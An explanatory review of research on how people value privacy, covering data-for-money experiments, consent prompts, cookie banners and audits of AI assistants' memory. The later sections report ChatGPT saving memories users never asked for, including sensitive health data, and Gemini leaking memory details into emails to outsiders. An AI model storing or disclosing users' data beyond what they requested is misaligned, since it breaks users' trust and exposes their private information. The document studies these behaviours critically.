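Participants who judge two ready-made answers give up nothing to get the better one. Economists instead pay people according to what they choose, so participants in their experiments earn less if they protect their data and must actually hand it over if they sell it. People can tell a pollster that privacy is priceless without giving anything up, so *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024) compares the amount people say they would accept for their data with the amount they accept in a real transaction.

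Ordinary purchases also involve real money, but companies sell privacy and service as one package. *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (Lin, 2020) gives the example of people who keep using Gmail after learning that Google analyses the text of their emails. They may care little about privacy, or they may care a lot but value Gmail more. An experimenter can tell these two explanations apart by paying cash for the data alone.

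### Known odds and unknown odds

Suppose a player draws a ball from a bag of 100 and loses money if it is red. A player who knows that 30 balls are red faces risk, meaning the outcome is uncertain but the odds are known. A player who knows only that between 10 and 50 are red faces ambiguity, because the odds are uncertain too. Many people prefer the bag with 30 red balls, even though 30 is also the middle of the other bag's range. Economists call this ambiguity aversion.

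Most privacy choices are ambiguous. Someone who connects an inbox to an assistant knows that the emails could leak, but can't tell whether the chance this year is 0.1% or 5%. The privacy calculus formula leaves out this uncertainty by using a single number for the chance of harm.

Earlier experiments suggested that ambiguity makes people less protective of their data. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites one by Acquisti and Grossklags in which people valued their information less when they were unsure who would receive it and why. In another, by Sachs and Schnurr, people facing a possible loss preferred not to learn how likely a privacy violation was.

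### A basket worth 15 coins more

Erlei and colleagues ran an experiment with 610 online participants. Participants first answered questions about their age, gender, income and other characteristics, and made choices that revealed their attitudes to risk, to waiting for money and to sharing it. They then chose between two product baskets in an imaginary online shop. The standard basket paid 20 coins, and a basket personalised by an AI system paid 35. To get the personalised basket, they had to click to submit three facts about themselves to the system. Fifty coins were worth a dollar, so the personalised basket paid an extra 30 cents.

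Personalising the AI system could cost participants money later. Each participant could then buy a product worth 150 coins to them from an algorithm that set the price. The algorithm normally charged 100 coins, but it charged 130 if the AI system had leaked the participant's data. The researchers told some participants that the chance of a leak was 30%, and told others only that it was between 10% and 50%.

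They also varied what could leak. Some participants risked leaking preference data (their attitudes to risk, waiting and sharing), and others demographic data (their gender, age and income range). A neutral group also submitted demographic data but faced no risk of a leak. Instead, a lottery with the same odds decided whether they paid a surcharge of 30 coins. Since the money at stake was the same, any difference between the neutral group and the others should come from how people feel about a leak.

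With known odds, personalising pays an average of 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins, which is 6 coins (12 cents) more than the standard basket. A person who refuses either dislikes the possibility of a leak by at least that much or dislikes taking risks with money. When the odds are unknown, the amount a person expects to give up by refusing depends on what they believe the odds to be.

| Chance of a leak the person believes in | Average payment from personalising | Dislike of a leak that is enough to make them refuse |
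|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 coins | 12 coins |
| 30% | 26 coins | 6 coins |
| 40% | 23 coins | 3 coins |
| 50% | 20 coins | None, since both baskets pay the same |

This calculation assumes that people would still buy the product at 130 coins. Someone who would pay 100 but refuses 130 on principle earns nothing after a leak, so a leak costs them 50 coins. At a 30% chance, that is 15 coins on average, which exactly cancels the gain from personalising. Such people may have been common. In the neutral group with known odds, participants who kept the standard basket would pay at most about 98 coins on average, and those who personalised would pay at most about 105. Some refusals may therefore reflect how people bargain rather than how they feel about privacy or risk. This affects the leak groups and the neutral group alike, so comparisons between them are still fair.

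### Vague odds kept people away

| Share who chose the personalised basket | Chance of a loss known to be 30% | Chance between 10% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Surcharge lottery, no leak | About 50% | 56% |
| Preference data could leak | About 50% | 42% |
| Demographic data could leak | About 50% | 34% |

When participants knew the odds, the threat of a leak had no detectable effect on how many personalised, but when they did not know the odds, fewer personalised if their data could leak than if they faced only the lottery. The gap between preference data and demographic data could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.24).

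Ordinary ambiguity aversion cannot explain this pattern, because people in the neutral group faced the same vague odds and were no less willing to personalise. Erlei and colleagues suggest that vague odds make people pessimistic, and that pessimism matters most to those who already dislike the thought of a leak. For example, a woman whose dislike is equivalent to losing 4 coins accepts if she knows that the chance of a leak is 30%, because she gains 6 coins on average. If she knows only the range and fears that the chance is nearer 40%, she expects to gain only 3 coins, which is less than her dislike, so she refuses. An equally pessimistic man who faces only a lottery also expects to gain 3 coins, but he accepts because he has no such dislike.

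Answers to a final questionnaire fit this account. People in the leak groups reported feeling more betrayed than people in the neutral group, by about one point on a five-point scale. They felt about equally betrayed whether the odds were known or unknown. The feeling may therefore have been present throughout but changed decisions only when the expected gain looked small.

The finding that leaks don't matter when people know the odds is less certain. Each group had about 100 people, and an experiment that small would miss a true drop of 10 percentage points more than half the time. A safer reading is that the threat of a leak probably matters more when the odds are vague. This is still relevant to real products, because a company that says only that "no system is completely secure" leaves its users to guess the odds.

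The experiment also provides little evidence about how much people dislike handing over data. Everyone had already given their details to the researchers, and everyone who personalised, including those in the neutral group, passed some of those details to the AI system. Any reluctance to do so would have lowered acceptance by a similar amount in every group, so it would not show up in comparisons between them. This reluctance may partly explain why about half of the participants turned down a basket that paid more on average.

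The AI system also did not learn anyone's habits over time. It used three facts collected minutes earlier, and the personalised basket paid 35 coins regardless of what those facts were. The leak went to a pricing algorithm, and people might react more strongly if another person saw their data. The loss was small and clearly described, and it came quickly, whereas a user who lets an assistant read years of email cannot list the possible harms, let alone put a monetary value on them.

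### Bidding for a guarantee

The participants could then bid for a privacy label that identified secure AI systems and so removed the chance of a leak in a second round. People in the neutral group could bid to skip the lottery. Erlei and colleagues used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) method, in which each person states the most they would pay and a computer then draws a price at random. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the person buys at the drawn price. Otherwise there is no sale and they pay nothing.

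With this method, people do best by bidding exactly what the label is worth to them. Suppose it is worth 10 coins to someone. If they bid 14, they also buy it at prices between 10 and 14, where they overpay. If they bid 6, they miss it at prices between 6 and 10, where they would have paid less than it is worth to them.

The label was worth at most 15 coins to anyone who only wanted to maximise their earnings, because a person who feared a leak could always take the standard basket and lose 15. People who had refused to personalise should therefore have bid 15. People who had personalised should have bid less, because their choice implied they expected to lose less than 15 from a possible leak. When the odds of a leak were known, a person who didn't mind leaks as such would expect to lose 9 coins.

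Instead, the average bid was 17.7 coins among participants who had personalised and 13.6 among those who had not. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people value certainty about privacy enough to overpay for it, and that companies might therefore recover the cost of independent checks.

The bids are weaker evidence for this than they look. People in the neutral group bid about as much to escape a lottery in which nothing leaked, so the bids may mostly measure a wish to avoid the surcharge. The bidding scale ran from 0 to 30 coins, so people who picked numbers at random would also have averaged 15. Mistakes also cost little, since a person who bid 17.7 instead of 15 would have lost about a quarter of a cent on average. Lin avoided BDM, citing earlier research in which it produced privacy valuations closer to people's stated attitudes than to their choices.

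People could revise their bids after learning the outcome, and these changes are better evidence that a leak hurts in itself. Those whose preference data had leaked raised their bids by 3.65 coins on average, and those whose demographic data had leaked raised theirs by 2.86. People who had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs, although they had lost just as much money. The samples are small, since probably only 25 to 30 people in each of the two data groups experienced a leak.

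In the second round, 80% of the people who had bought the label chose the personalised basket, compared with 43% of those who had not. The personalised basket now paid label buyers 15 coins more with no chance of a leak, yet a fifth of them refused it. Some may not have been paying attention, but others may have disliked giving their data to an AI system. The calculus counts this dislike of being observed separately from harm.

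People whose data had leaked in the first round were also much more likely to personalise in the second. Erlei and colleagues think this may reflect habituation or resignation. A simpler explanation is that only people who had personalised could have had a leak, and people who personalise once tend to do so again. A fair test would compare them with people who had also personalised in the first round but whose data had not leaked.

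### The price to sell and the price to protect

Researchers can measure the monetary value people place on their personal data in two ways. Willingness to accept is the lowest payment for which someone would give up their privacy, and willingness to pay is the most they would spend to protect it. People usually ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it, so the first amount may be higher than the second even when the sum is small.

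*What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) reports an experiment in which about half of the shoppers who started with an anonymous $10 gift card kept it, but only about a tenth of those who started with a traceable $12 card swapped it for the anonymous one. Two other groups started with no card and chose between them. When the sheet described the anonymous card first, 42.2% picked it, compared with 26.7% when it came second. That difference was only marginally significant, but it suggests that the order in which options are listed may affect how much people appear to value privacy.

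To compare the result with research on ordinary goods, Acquisti and colleagues assumed that anonymity was worth $2 to everyone who chose it and nothing to everyone else. The average value is then about $1.04 for people who started with anonymity and $0.19 for people who started without it. The ratio is 5.47, compared with an average of 2.92 for ordinary goods. Cofone repeats the figure as a comparison of prices, but nobody in the experiment named a price. Because of the $2 assumption, the ratio shows only that people who started with the anonymous card were about five times as likely to choose it as people who started without it. The experiment is clear evidence that the starting point matters, but much weaker evidence that it matters more for privacy than for ordinary goods.

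The usual explanation is loss aversion, people's tendency to dislike a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Someone who starts with privacy feels selling it as a loss, and someone who starts with $12 feels giving up $2 for privacy as a loss. Acquisti and colleagues also report a suggestion by the marketing professor Shane Frederick that sellers name high prices to show that their dignity is not for sale, while buyers name low ones because they reject the idea that they should have to pay for privacy. This would explain why some people refuse any offer for their data and also refuse to buy a privacy tool.

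Frederick's idea fits the results of a survey of American adults in *Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets* (2021). The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would charge $80 a month for access to it. The paper concludes that policymakers should give such figures little or no weight. No money changed hands, so a respondent could name $80 as a protest. The shoppers with gift cards could not do this, so their inconsistency is harder to dismiss.

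Acquisti and colleagues describe a possible self-reinforcing cycle. People who feel they have little privacy value it less, so they are readier to sell their data, and selling it leaves them feeling they have even less privacy. If an assistant's memory is on from the first day, users may be willing to leave it on partly because it has been on. The evidence comes from 349 women at one shopping mall near Pittsburgh and covers a single choice, so it shows how the cycle could start but not that it continues.

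People also put different prices on different kinds of data. *A review of approaches to the value of privacy* (2017) describes an auction in Spain where internet users asked about €25 for facts such as age, gender, address and economic status, but only about €7 for data collected while they browsed. Habit-learning systems depend mostly on the second kind. Software can often infer a person's age, income and interests from browsing data, so people who sold it cheaply may also have revealed facts they priced higher.

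Results on willingness to pay for protection are mixed. In the shopping search engine experiment, most people paid extra for better privacy once they saw it beside the price. The 2017 review describes a field experiment in which one of two similar DVDs cost €1 less but required more personal details. According to Acquisti and colleagues, these buyers would not pay extra for privacy when nothing drew their attention to it. Erlei and colleagues offered a label that was about as visible as possible and came with a perfect guarantee. Real labels often fail to match what a company does, so people have reason to pay less for them.

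### Disliking disclosure, or fearing its consequences

Shoppers who chose the anonymous card often gave privacy as a reason, and in particular said they did not want anyone to track them. Only one mentioned danger, saying that the card "seemed to be safer". Lin put separate monetary values on people's dislike of disclosure itself (an intrinsic preference for privacy) and their concern about its economic consequences (an instrumental preference).

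In Lin's model, a person shares data when

P − L − c > 0

where P is the payment for the data, L is the expected loss from what it reveals, and c is the intrinsic dislike of sharing. This closely resembles the privacy calculus, with L in the place of expected harm and c in the place of the dislike of being observed.

To measure L and c separately, Lin first had people answer a market research survey about smartwatches, including questions about their income, age, ethnicity and family. They did not yet know they would be asked to share their answers. A new screen then asked which answers they would share with a smartwatch maker, which was in fact fictitious. Because the survey came first, Lin knew the details even of people who declined to share them, unless they had chosen "prefer not to say". The analysis covered 2,583 people.

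For one group, each shared answer added one percentage point to the chance of winning a gift card, whatever the answer was. These people had no economic reason to hide anything, so their refusals measure c. The other group learned that the company wanted high earners who planned to buy a digital device, and would give them a better chance of winning than everyone else. This gave some people a reason to hide their answers, so the difference between the groups measures L. By varying the value of the gift card, Lin could express both c and L in dollars.

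According to Lin, people's average intrinsic dislike of sharing a piece of demographic information ranged from $0.14 to $2.37, but the 5% who minded most valued each piece at at least $2.19 to $5.08, depending on the type. To get data from a representative group that included those people, a company would have to pay up to $29.72 per person for a full profile.

These amounts are large compared with the stakes in the basket experiment, where a dislike worth 12 cents was enough to make a person refuse at known odds. Many of Lin's participants would have turned down the extra 30 cents in that experiment. The two results are compatible because Erlei and colleagues measured only the additional dislike of a leak, while Lin measured the dislike of sharing at all.

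People in the second group mostly understood how their answers would affect their reward, but they did not always act on it. With plans to buy a device, the people who withheld data were roughly those it would have made look bad, which fits the argument that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. Income showed the reverse pattern, as Lin reports, with people who stood to gain by revealing a high income more likely to withhold it. A company that treated silence about income as a sign of poverty would therefore have been wrong about many of its customers. An insurer or lender that drew conclusions from a user's decision to turn off an assistant's memory could make the same mistake.

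Lin's intrinsic category includes vague fears of misuse, such as identity theft, as long as they have nothing to do with what the company said it would do with the data. Some of the $2.37 may therefore reflect fear of harm that people could not specify, which seems to matter when odds are vague. The dollar amounts could also be too high or too low. About 65% of participants would have preferred a sure reward to a lottery with the same average value, which would make the estimates too high if they discounted the lottery. But people who regularly answer surveys for money are probably less bothered by sharing data than others are, which would make the estimates too low for the general population.

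People can also object to sharing data because someone else profits from it. In *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, an experiment with real payments, participants produced identifiable data about their own psychology and could release it to a stranger for money. They were less willing to do so when the stranger could profit further by reselling the data. They could have resented that profit, or feared harm because resale would spread the data more widely. Either way, people will give up money for what a company offers when it promises not to sell what it learns.

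### Small rewards and other people's data

People sometimes give up other people's privacy for a small payment. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2017) reports on a field experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which introduced a digital wallet to thousands of its students. A small incentive sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy.

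This contrasts with the interviews, in which people often described guarding others' details more carefully than their own. The students may have been less scrupulous, or an immediate reward may influence people more than a principle they mention in conversation. Because the calculus includes only the decision-maker's own losses, it easily explains why someone would sell a friend's information cheaply, but it is less able to explain why some interviewees refused to reveal a colleague's name to a chatbot when nobody would have known.

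The researchers also listed the wallets in random order, and the order affected which wallet students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information made students more willing to give up data, and more information about the privacy trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to what they said they wanted. Athey and colleagues conclude that giving people notice and a choice is unlikely to protect them.

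That conclusion is too strong given the basket experiment, where precise odds did seem to change what people chose. The kind of information may explain the difference. Students can learn from a wallet's description how its design affects their privacy, but they have to work out what that means for them. "A 30% chance of losing 60 cents" is immediately clear, though companies can seldom be so exact about their own security.

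### Pricing a chatbot, and pricing what it knows

Experiments with AI assistants in 2025 and 2026 have mostly measured what people would pay for the assistant. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) method to find out what people would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI models they had just talked to. Participants state the most they would pay and, if that covers the cost of providing the service, get access at cost. The bids measure how much people value each model, but not how much they value privacy, because nobody had to share more data to get a better model.

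In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) offered Americans compensation for giving up AI chatbots for a month. The average amount they required rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, and the median rose from $3.40 to $11.40. The average is much higher than the median because half would stop for $11.40 or less, while a minority required far more.

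These figures already reflect some of people's dislike of data collection. A person who stops using a chatbot also stops telling it things, so the compensation they ask for is the value of the help minus how much they mind the data collection. A user who gets $30 of help a month and would pay $20 to avoid the data collection would give up the chatbot for $10, as would a user who gets $10 of help and doesn't mind the collection. A private version of the same chatbot would be worth $20 more to the first user and nothing extra to the second.

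*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* comes closer to pricing the data itself. Its 300 participants, all American ChatGPT users, judged hypothetical trades of personal data for benefits such as a subscription worth $200. Because the trades weren't real, they gave up nothing by refusing. Like the survey respondents who asked for $80 a month, they may have been stating a principle.

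Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025), in *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data*, studied whether people would sell a package of their data from X, formerly Twitter. Offering a marketplace raised willingness by 12 to 25 percentage points. Willingness fell by 5 or 6 points when the buyers were companies rather than researchers, and privacy protections made no detectable difference. People may have doubted the protections, or thought that posts that were already public didn't need them. The same protections might matter more for conversations with a chatbot, which are private.

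To put a monetary value on an assistant's memory, researchers would have to let people keep the assistant and pay them to switch the memory on or off. They could pay some users to turn it on and others to turn it off, since the gift card results suggest that the two groups will value it differently. They would also have to run the experiment for months, because the memory is empty on the first day and users have little to put a price on.

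## Consent choices in products people use

People who answer a consent request, such as an iPhone app's request to track them, are making a real choice about a service they use, whereas participants in most scenario experiments only say what they would do. But a company usually writes the question, picks the default and controls how much work it takes to refuse, so the answers partly reflect the company's decisions.

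### Defaults and the effort of refusing

With an opt-in design, a company uses people's data only after they agree. With an opt-out design, it uses the data until they object. A product can also make people choose before they continue, so that no default applies.

Even a small effort can keep people at the default if they have no strong view. The household with the learning thermostat expected to be $15 a year better off by letting the device learn, but $5 worse off after hearing about the maker's data breach. If it would pay $20 to avoid the nuisance of finding and understanding the setting, it will keep the default both before and after the breach. Its behaviour would therefore be a misleading guide to its preference if learning were off by default before the breach, or on by default after it.

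Suppose people weigh the benefits of accepting against the drawbacks, as in the privacy calculus, but changing the setting also takes effort. Under opt-in, they accept only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks by more than that effort. Under opt-out, they refuse only if the drawbacks outweigh the benefits by more than that effort. Everyone in between keeps the company's default. If 15 people in 100 want the system enough to turn it on and 20 object enough to turn it off, 15% accept under opt-in and 80% accept under opt-out, even though their preferences are the same. People who go against a default therefore reveal more about what they want than people who keep it.

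A company can make refusing harder than accepting, for example by putting "accept" one click away and "refuse" three. The wording of the request can also affect people's choices by changing what they think will happen to their data.

### Apple's tracking prompt

Until April 2021, an app on an Apple device could follow people across other companies' apps, using an identifier that Apple assigns to each device, unless they had found a setting that limited this. Since then, Apple has required each app to first show a standard message asking to "track" the user, who must either allow it or choose "Ask App Not to Track".

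Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023) measured the effect in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, using records of about 30 billion advertising slots a day in 19 countries. The table shows how they calculated the trackable share of American traffic on Apple devices for the first and last days they studied.

| | 1 April 2021, before the prompt | 31 March 2022, after the prompt |
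|---|---|---|
| Belonged to adults, since apps may not track children | 93% | 93% |
| Of those, had not blocked tracking for the whole device | 79% | 54% |
| Of those, received a request from the app | Not required | 93% |
| Of those, allowed tracking | Not required | 36% |
| Share of all traffic that advertisers could track | 74% | 17% |

Over the whole period, the average share of trackable traffic on Apple devices fell from 73% to 18%. About 94% of traffic from Android phones, which Apple's change did not affect, remained trackable, so a general turn against tracking cannot explain the fall. Across the 19 countries, the average fall was about 46 percentage points, and the smallest, in Indonesia, was about 24.

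The old figure of 74% must therefore have included many people who did not want tracking but had never heard of the setting or had not bothered to change it. Others may have been content with tracking until the word "track" made them think about it.

The share of adult traffic from devices that blocked all tracking also rose, from 21% to 46%. Kraft and colleagues find this remarkable because users could now answer app by app. The default still let apps ask, so these people had changed the setting themselves. They may have disliked tracking or become tired of being asked, as Kraft and colleagues suggest, so their refusal doesn't necessarily reflect a view about their data.

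An acceptance rate also depends on whom it leaves out. Of the traffic that received a request, 36% allowed tracking. If the rate included adults who had blocked all requests, and every app had asked the rest, it would be 54% × 36%, or about 19%. The actual share of all traffic was 17%. An advertiser could accurately quote 36%, and a privacy campaigner 17%. Kraft and colleagues found that, across countries and days, when more people blocked all requests, those who still received them said yes more often. A high rate among people who see a prompt can therefore mean that the most reluctant people have already blocked requests.

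Companies have a strong reason to care about the wording. Advertisers in the United States paid 51% more for a slot when they could track the user, and Kraft and colleagues estimate that the change cut publishers' US advertising revenue from Apple users by 21%. Koschella runs an advertising technology company, but the trackable shares come from traffic counts rather than judgement.

Refusing the prompt also gives people less privacy than they might think. A company can still track them across its own apps. Kraft and colleagues cite research finding that many British apps could still collect device details after the change and use them to recognise groups of users or even individuals.

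When Apple wants data for its own adverts, it uses a different prompt from the one it requires other companies to show. Apple's version describes the benefits of personalised adverts, avoids the word "track" and displays the option to accept more prominently. In *ATT vs. Personalized Ads*, Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) randomly showed 11,000 iPhone users in the United States and Britain one of the two styles. The request came from Apple or from a company such as Nike, Facebook or Walmart, and participants reported whether they would accept.

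Only 13% of participants accepted the prompt that Apple imposes on other companies, compared with 25% for the style Apple uses for its own prompts. The gap was about the same for social media, news, delivery and consumer brands. Even people who said they liked personalised adverts were about 15 percentage points less likely to accept the imposed prompt. That prompt also made participants 9 percentage points more likely to believe, wrongly, that accepting would let the company see their location, so some of them were refusing access that the company had not requested.

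Baviskar and colleagues changed the wording, layout and description of benefits together, so they cannot tell which mattered most. Two of the five authors work for Meta, which sells advertising and benefits if regulators think Apple's prompt is unfair. Random assignment makes the comparison between the prompts sound, but a 25% acceptance rate is no closer to a "true" preference than 13%, because Apple's friendlier wording also steers people.

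Apps can add their own explanation around Apple's request for permission to track. *Ask App Not to Track*, by DeGiulio, Lee and Birrell, examined how the 200 most popular free iPhone apps did this. According to Baviskar and colleagues, the study found that an extra screen before the request had no significant effect on whether people accepted. Explaining the request in advance may therefore do little to change people's decisions.

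### Cookie banners

Websites have much more freedom in how they ask for consent. The experiments in *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) covered 82,890 visitors to a German online shop over four months, and varied the cookie notice's position, the number of choices and whether the design nudged people towards accepting. According to Kraft and colleagues' summary, between 4% and 42% of visitors responded to the notice, depending on the design, and 67% to 83% of those who responded accepted.

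Suppose 83% of the people who respond to a shop's consent notice accept. If 4% of visitors respond, about 3% of all visitors have agreed, and if 42% respond, about 35% have. The shop could claim an 83% consent rate in either case, even though most visitors would have expressed no view and the default would determine what happens to their data.

People accept much more often when they have no easy way to refuse. Kraft and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40 Americans responded to eight banner designs. They accepted 55% of the time overall, but 77% when the banner had no button to refuse immediately.

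Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) provide the strongest evidence in *Designing Consent*, because they followed people across many websites. Participants installed a browser extension that randomly changed the design of the cookie banners they saw. When the design wasn't manipulative, they accepted all cookies more than half the time. When a banner hid some options behind an extra click, people shifted strongly towards the options they could still see. The researchers reported in an earlier account, *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, that purely visual tricks had much smaller effects.

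This pattern fits the effort explanation. A bright "accept" button leaves refusal one click away, but hiding the "refuse" option makes refusing take more effort, and people with a weak preference will not make that effort on site after site. Better-known companies also got more consent, as we would expect if trust lowers people's estimate of the risk. Hiding options did not increase that advantage.

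The registration for the experiment, *Cookie Consent Dark Patterns and Website Competition*, lists closing the banner without choosing as a separate outcome. This was wise, because Farronato and colleagues found that many people did this. Their survey also showed considerable confusion about the default. Someone who closes a banner believing that this refuses cookies may have accepted them.

Farronato and colleagues then used the choices to estimate which design would leave people best off, given their cookie preferences and the time it takes to answer. Among designs that ask on each site, the best one shows every option clearly and accepts cookies if people make no choice. In the earlier account, the best banner left people 11% better off than the most common one and reduced consent rates by 17%. Letting people choose once in the browser would help much more because it would end the repeated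 questions.

The estimate treats people's choices between clearly visible options as evidence of what is good for them. But if people accept because they do not know what a tracker can infer, the design that best matches their choices may not be the best one for them.

### What people lose when personalisation stops

Acceptance rates are a poor measure of how useful personalisation is. Tianshu Sun and colleagues measured its usefulness at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, by randomly selecting 555,800 customers and stopping the homepage from using their personal data to choose recommendations. The recommendations became more concentrated on the same products, and customers clicked on fewer products, browsed less and bought less. The change hurt niche sellers more than others.

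Customers bought less when the experiment removed personalisation from the page, so they evidently found the personalised page more useful. This is better evidence of a benefit than a questionnaire because they did not know that researchers were comparing pages. But the fall in sales overstates what they lost, since someone who does not buy a pair of shoes keeps the money and may not have needed the shoes. These customers also had not asked for personalisation to be removed. People who would choose to switch it off may get less from it, or may care enough about privacy to accept a worse page.

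Alibaba's customers could also shop in other ways, such as searching for a product by name. Recommendations may matter less to people who know what they want, and a company's case for needing a long record of their behaviour is also weakest then.

### What ChatGPT saved without a request

AI assistants often show people no consent prompt. When OpenAI began testing ChatGPT's memory in February 2024, it said the feature would be on by default, according to Campus Technology's *ChatGPT Piloting Selective 'Memory' Feature* (2024). Users could see what ChatGPT remembered, delete particular memories or turn the feature off.

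In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the accounts of 80 regular users, most of them in Europe and the United States. The users had used their right under EU law to get a copy of their data from OpenAI, and then donated it. Sixty-five of them had at least one saved memory, for a total of 2,050 memories.

Only 84 of those entries, or 4%, followed a message in which the user seemed to ask ChatGPT to remember or forget something. ChatGPT started the other 96% itself. Dash and colleagues searched for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", so they would have missed requests worded differently, like "keep that in mind for next time". However, Zaman and Hoque's audit in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan used a looser search that allowed for typing errors and several languages, and still found that users had requested under 5% of entries. Missed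 requests are therefore unlikely to raise the 4% much.

The search could also count requests that users never made, because text they paste in may contain phrases such as "remember this". When Jarin and colleagues pasted such text into assistants, as someone might do with an email they wanted to summarise, Copilot stored 25% more personal details and Claude stored 15% more.

OpenAI says that saved memories originally relied on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember a trip. The audits suggest that ChatGPT saved memories from much more than instructions. One OpenAI help page showed it saving a memory after a user wrote only that they preferred work-life balance.

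Dash and colleagues also sorted the entries by content.

- **Personal data.** About 28% of entries contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 7% contained data in the law's specially protected categories, such as health. Of the users with memories, 54% had at least one entry in a protected category, although OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless a user asked.
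- **Psychological information.** About 52% of entries described a mental state. One example was a fear of failure in making major career decisions.
- **Grounding.** On average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared in what the user had written or in earlier memories.

GPT-4o, an AI model, sorted the entries. In a sample of 100, its labels for personal data matched the researchers' 74% of the time, while the two researchers agreed with each other 88% of the time, so the 28% share of entries with personal data is a rough figure. Garimella's separate analysis gives some support to its scale. He found names in 14.6% of a larger set of memories, compared with about 11% of all entries in Dash and colleagues' data, where names appeared in 41% of the entries with personal data.

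GPT-4o agreed with the researchers much more often on psychological information, at 93%, but that label is broader than it sounds because it includes preferences and goals, which made up 73% of the psychological entries. A note that someone wants shorter answers could count, as could the note about fear of failure. The 52% therefore shows that ChatGPT records what people want, which is the purpose of the feature, but it doesn't measure how much of that information users would find intimate.

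The 84% measures shared words, not accuracy. The more a user has written, the more likely any given word is to appear somewhere in their chats. When Dash and colleagues compared entries with just the message that triggered them, the share was 47%. They also asked GPT-4o to judge whether each entry followed from what the user had said. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported.

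Some of the unsupported entries came from files that GPT-4o had not seen. In others, ChatGPT had inferred slightly more than the user said. A user who asked for "bands like Nirvana" got the entry "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true, though the request could have been for a friend's party.

Dash and colleagues built a tool that warns users what ChatGPT might remember from a message before they send it, and lets them choose a less personal version. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. In a test on 36 messages, GPT-4o rated the reworded version as revealing less about the user in at least 94% of cases, and the researchers thought the answers were still as useful about nine times in ten. But users may tire of repeated warnings, as some iPhone users may have tired of tracking requests.

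### Knowing about memory and turning it off

A user who leaves memory on may like it or may not know about it. Ghimire, Dhungana and colleagues surveyed 150 people for *Cybersecurity Assessment of ChatGPT's Memory Feature* and found that many had used ChatGPT extensively without knowing it had a memory. Some had heard of the feature, but most did not know in detail how to manage it. This fits the interviews, where most of the Chinese users had never opened the memory page.

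There is no figure for the share of users who know about ChatGPT's memory and have turned it off. In Dash and colleagues' audit, 15 of 80 users had no saved memories, and in Zaman and Hoque's, 291 of 1,057 (about 28%) had none. Some of them may have turned memory off, as Zaman and Hoque suggest, but others may never have said anything that ChatGPT saved. Users with saved memories could also have turned the feature off later.

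Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, came close to measuring whether people choose to keep personalisation on. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to study how personalisation changes chatbots' answers. They had the ChatGPT users open the memory page, and asked whether they had known about the feature and would keep using it. At the end they offered instructions for turning personalisation off. Their paper focuses on the chatbots' answers and does not report what the users chose.

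ChatGPT's memory notices may not reach everyone. In Zaman and Hoque's tests, the message that ChatGPT had updated its memory did not appear every time it saved something.

Both audits cover an older design that kept a list of separate memories. In June 2026, OpenAI began moving users to the stronger version of dreaming, its background process for memory, and gave them a summary page. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, they can also ask ChatGPT not to mention a subject again, and some can switch back to the old list.

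The summary can leave out details, and the sources listed below a personalised answer may not include everything that shaped it. "Don't mention this again" is easy to misread, because it makes ChatGPT bring up the subject less often but doesn't delete the original chat or file.

Removing a fact takes much more work than letting ChatGPT learn it. To remove a diagnosis, a user has to delete it from the summary and any saved memory, delete every chat and file that mentions it, including archived chats, and disconnect any email account that contains it. OpenAI may keep records of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Turning memory off is simpler, but it leaves the old chats in place, and ChatGPT may learn from them again if the user turns memory back on.

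Deletion may also be incomplete. After Jarin and colleagues deleted everything from their test accounts, the five assistants disclosed far less about the invented users, but each still disclosed some information.

OpenAI turns on ChatGPT's new memory by default for ordinary users, who can opt out. In ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise workspaces for regulated data, it is off until an administrator makes it available.

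### Signing up for agents, and turning down Recall

Using a personal agent takes a more deliberate choice, because people have to set it up and connect their accounts. CNA reported in October 2026 that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse in a month and a half. That is roughly 3% of adults in those countries, a fast uptake for a product that reads people's messages.

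But setting up an account is only the first choice. Zuckerberg's figure does not show how many people connected their email, how many later disconnected it, or how many tried Muse once out of curiosity. OpenAI's decision in December to offer its dots to subscribers paying $20 a month is even weaker evidence of acceptance, because subscribers who can have an agent may not want one.

People may also agree to two features separately, such as an assistant remembering details about their health and an assistant sending their email, without considering what could happen when one assistant does both. Jarin and colleagues showed that Gemini could put details from a test account's memory into an email to an outsider, and measured a leakage rate of 31.9%.

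Microsoft's Recall is the clearest case of public refusal. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 for a new line of Windows computers. It would save a screenshot every few seconds so that owners could later search for anything they had seen. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default and pointed out that the screenshots would stay on the computer.

Security researchers soon showed that malicious software could read the stored record. In June, Microsoft made Recall opt-in and added encryption and an identity check, then withdrew it from the launch for further testing. Microsoft did not release the feature to the general public until April 2025. Signal, a private messaging app, responded by blocking Windows from capturing its chats.

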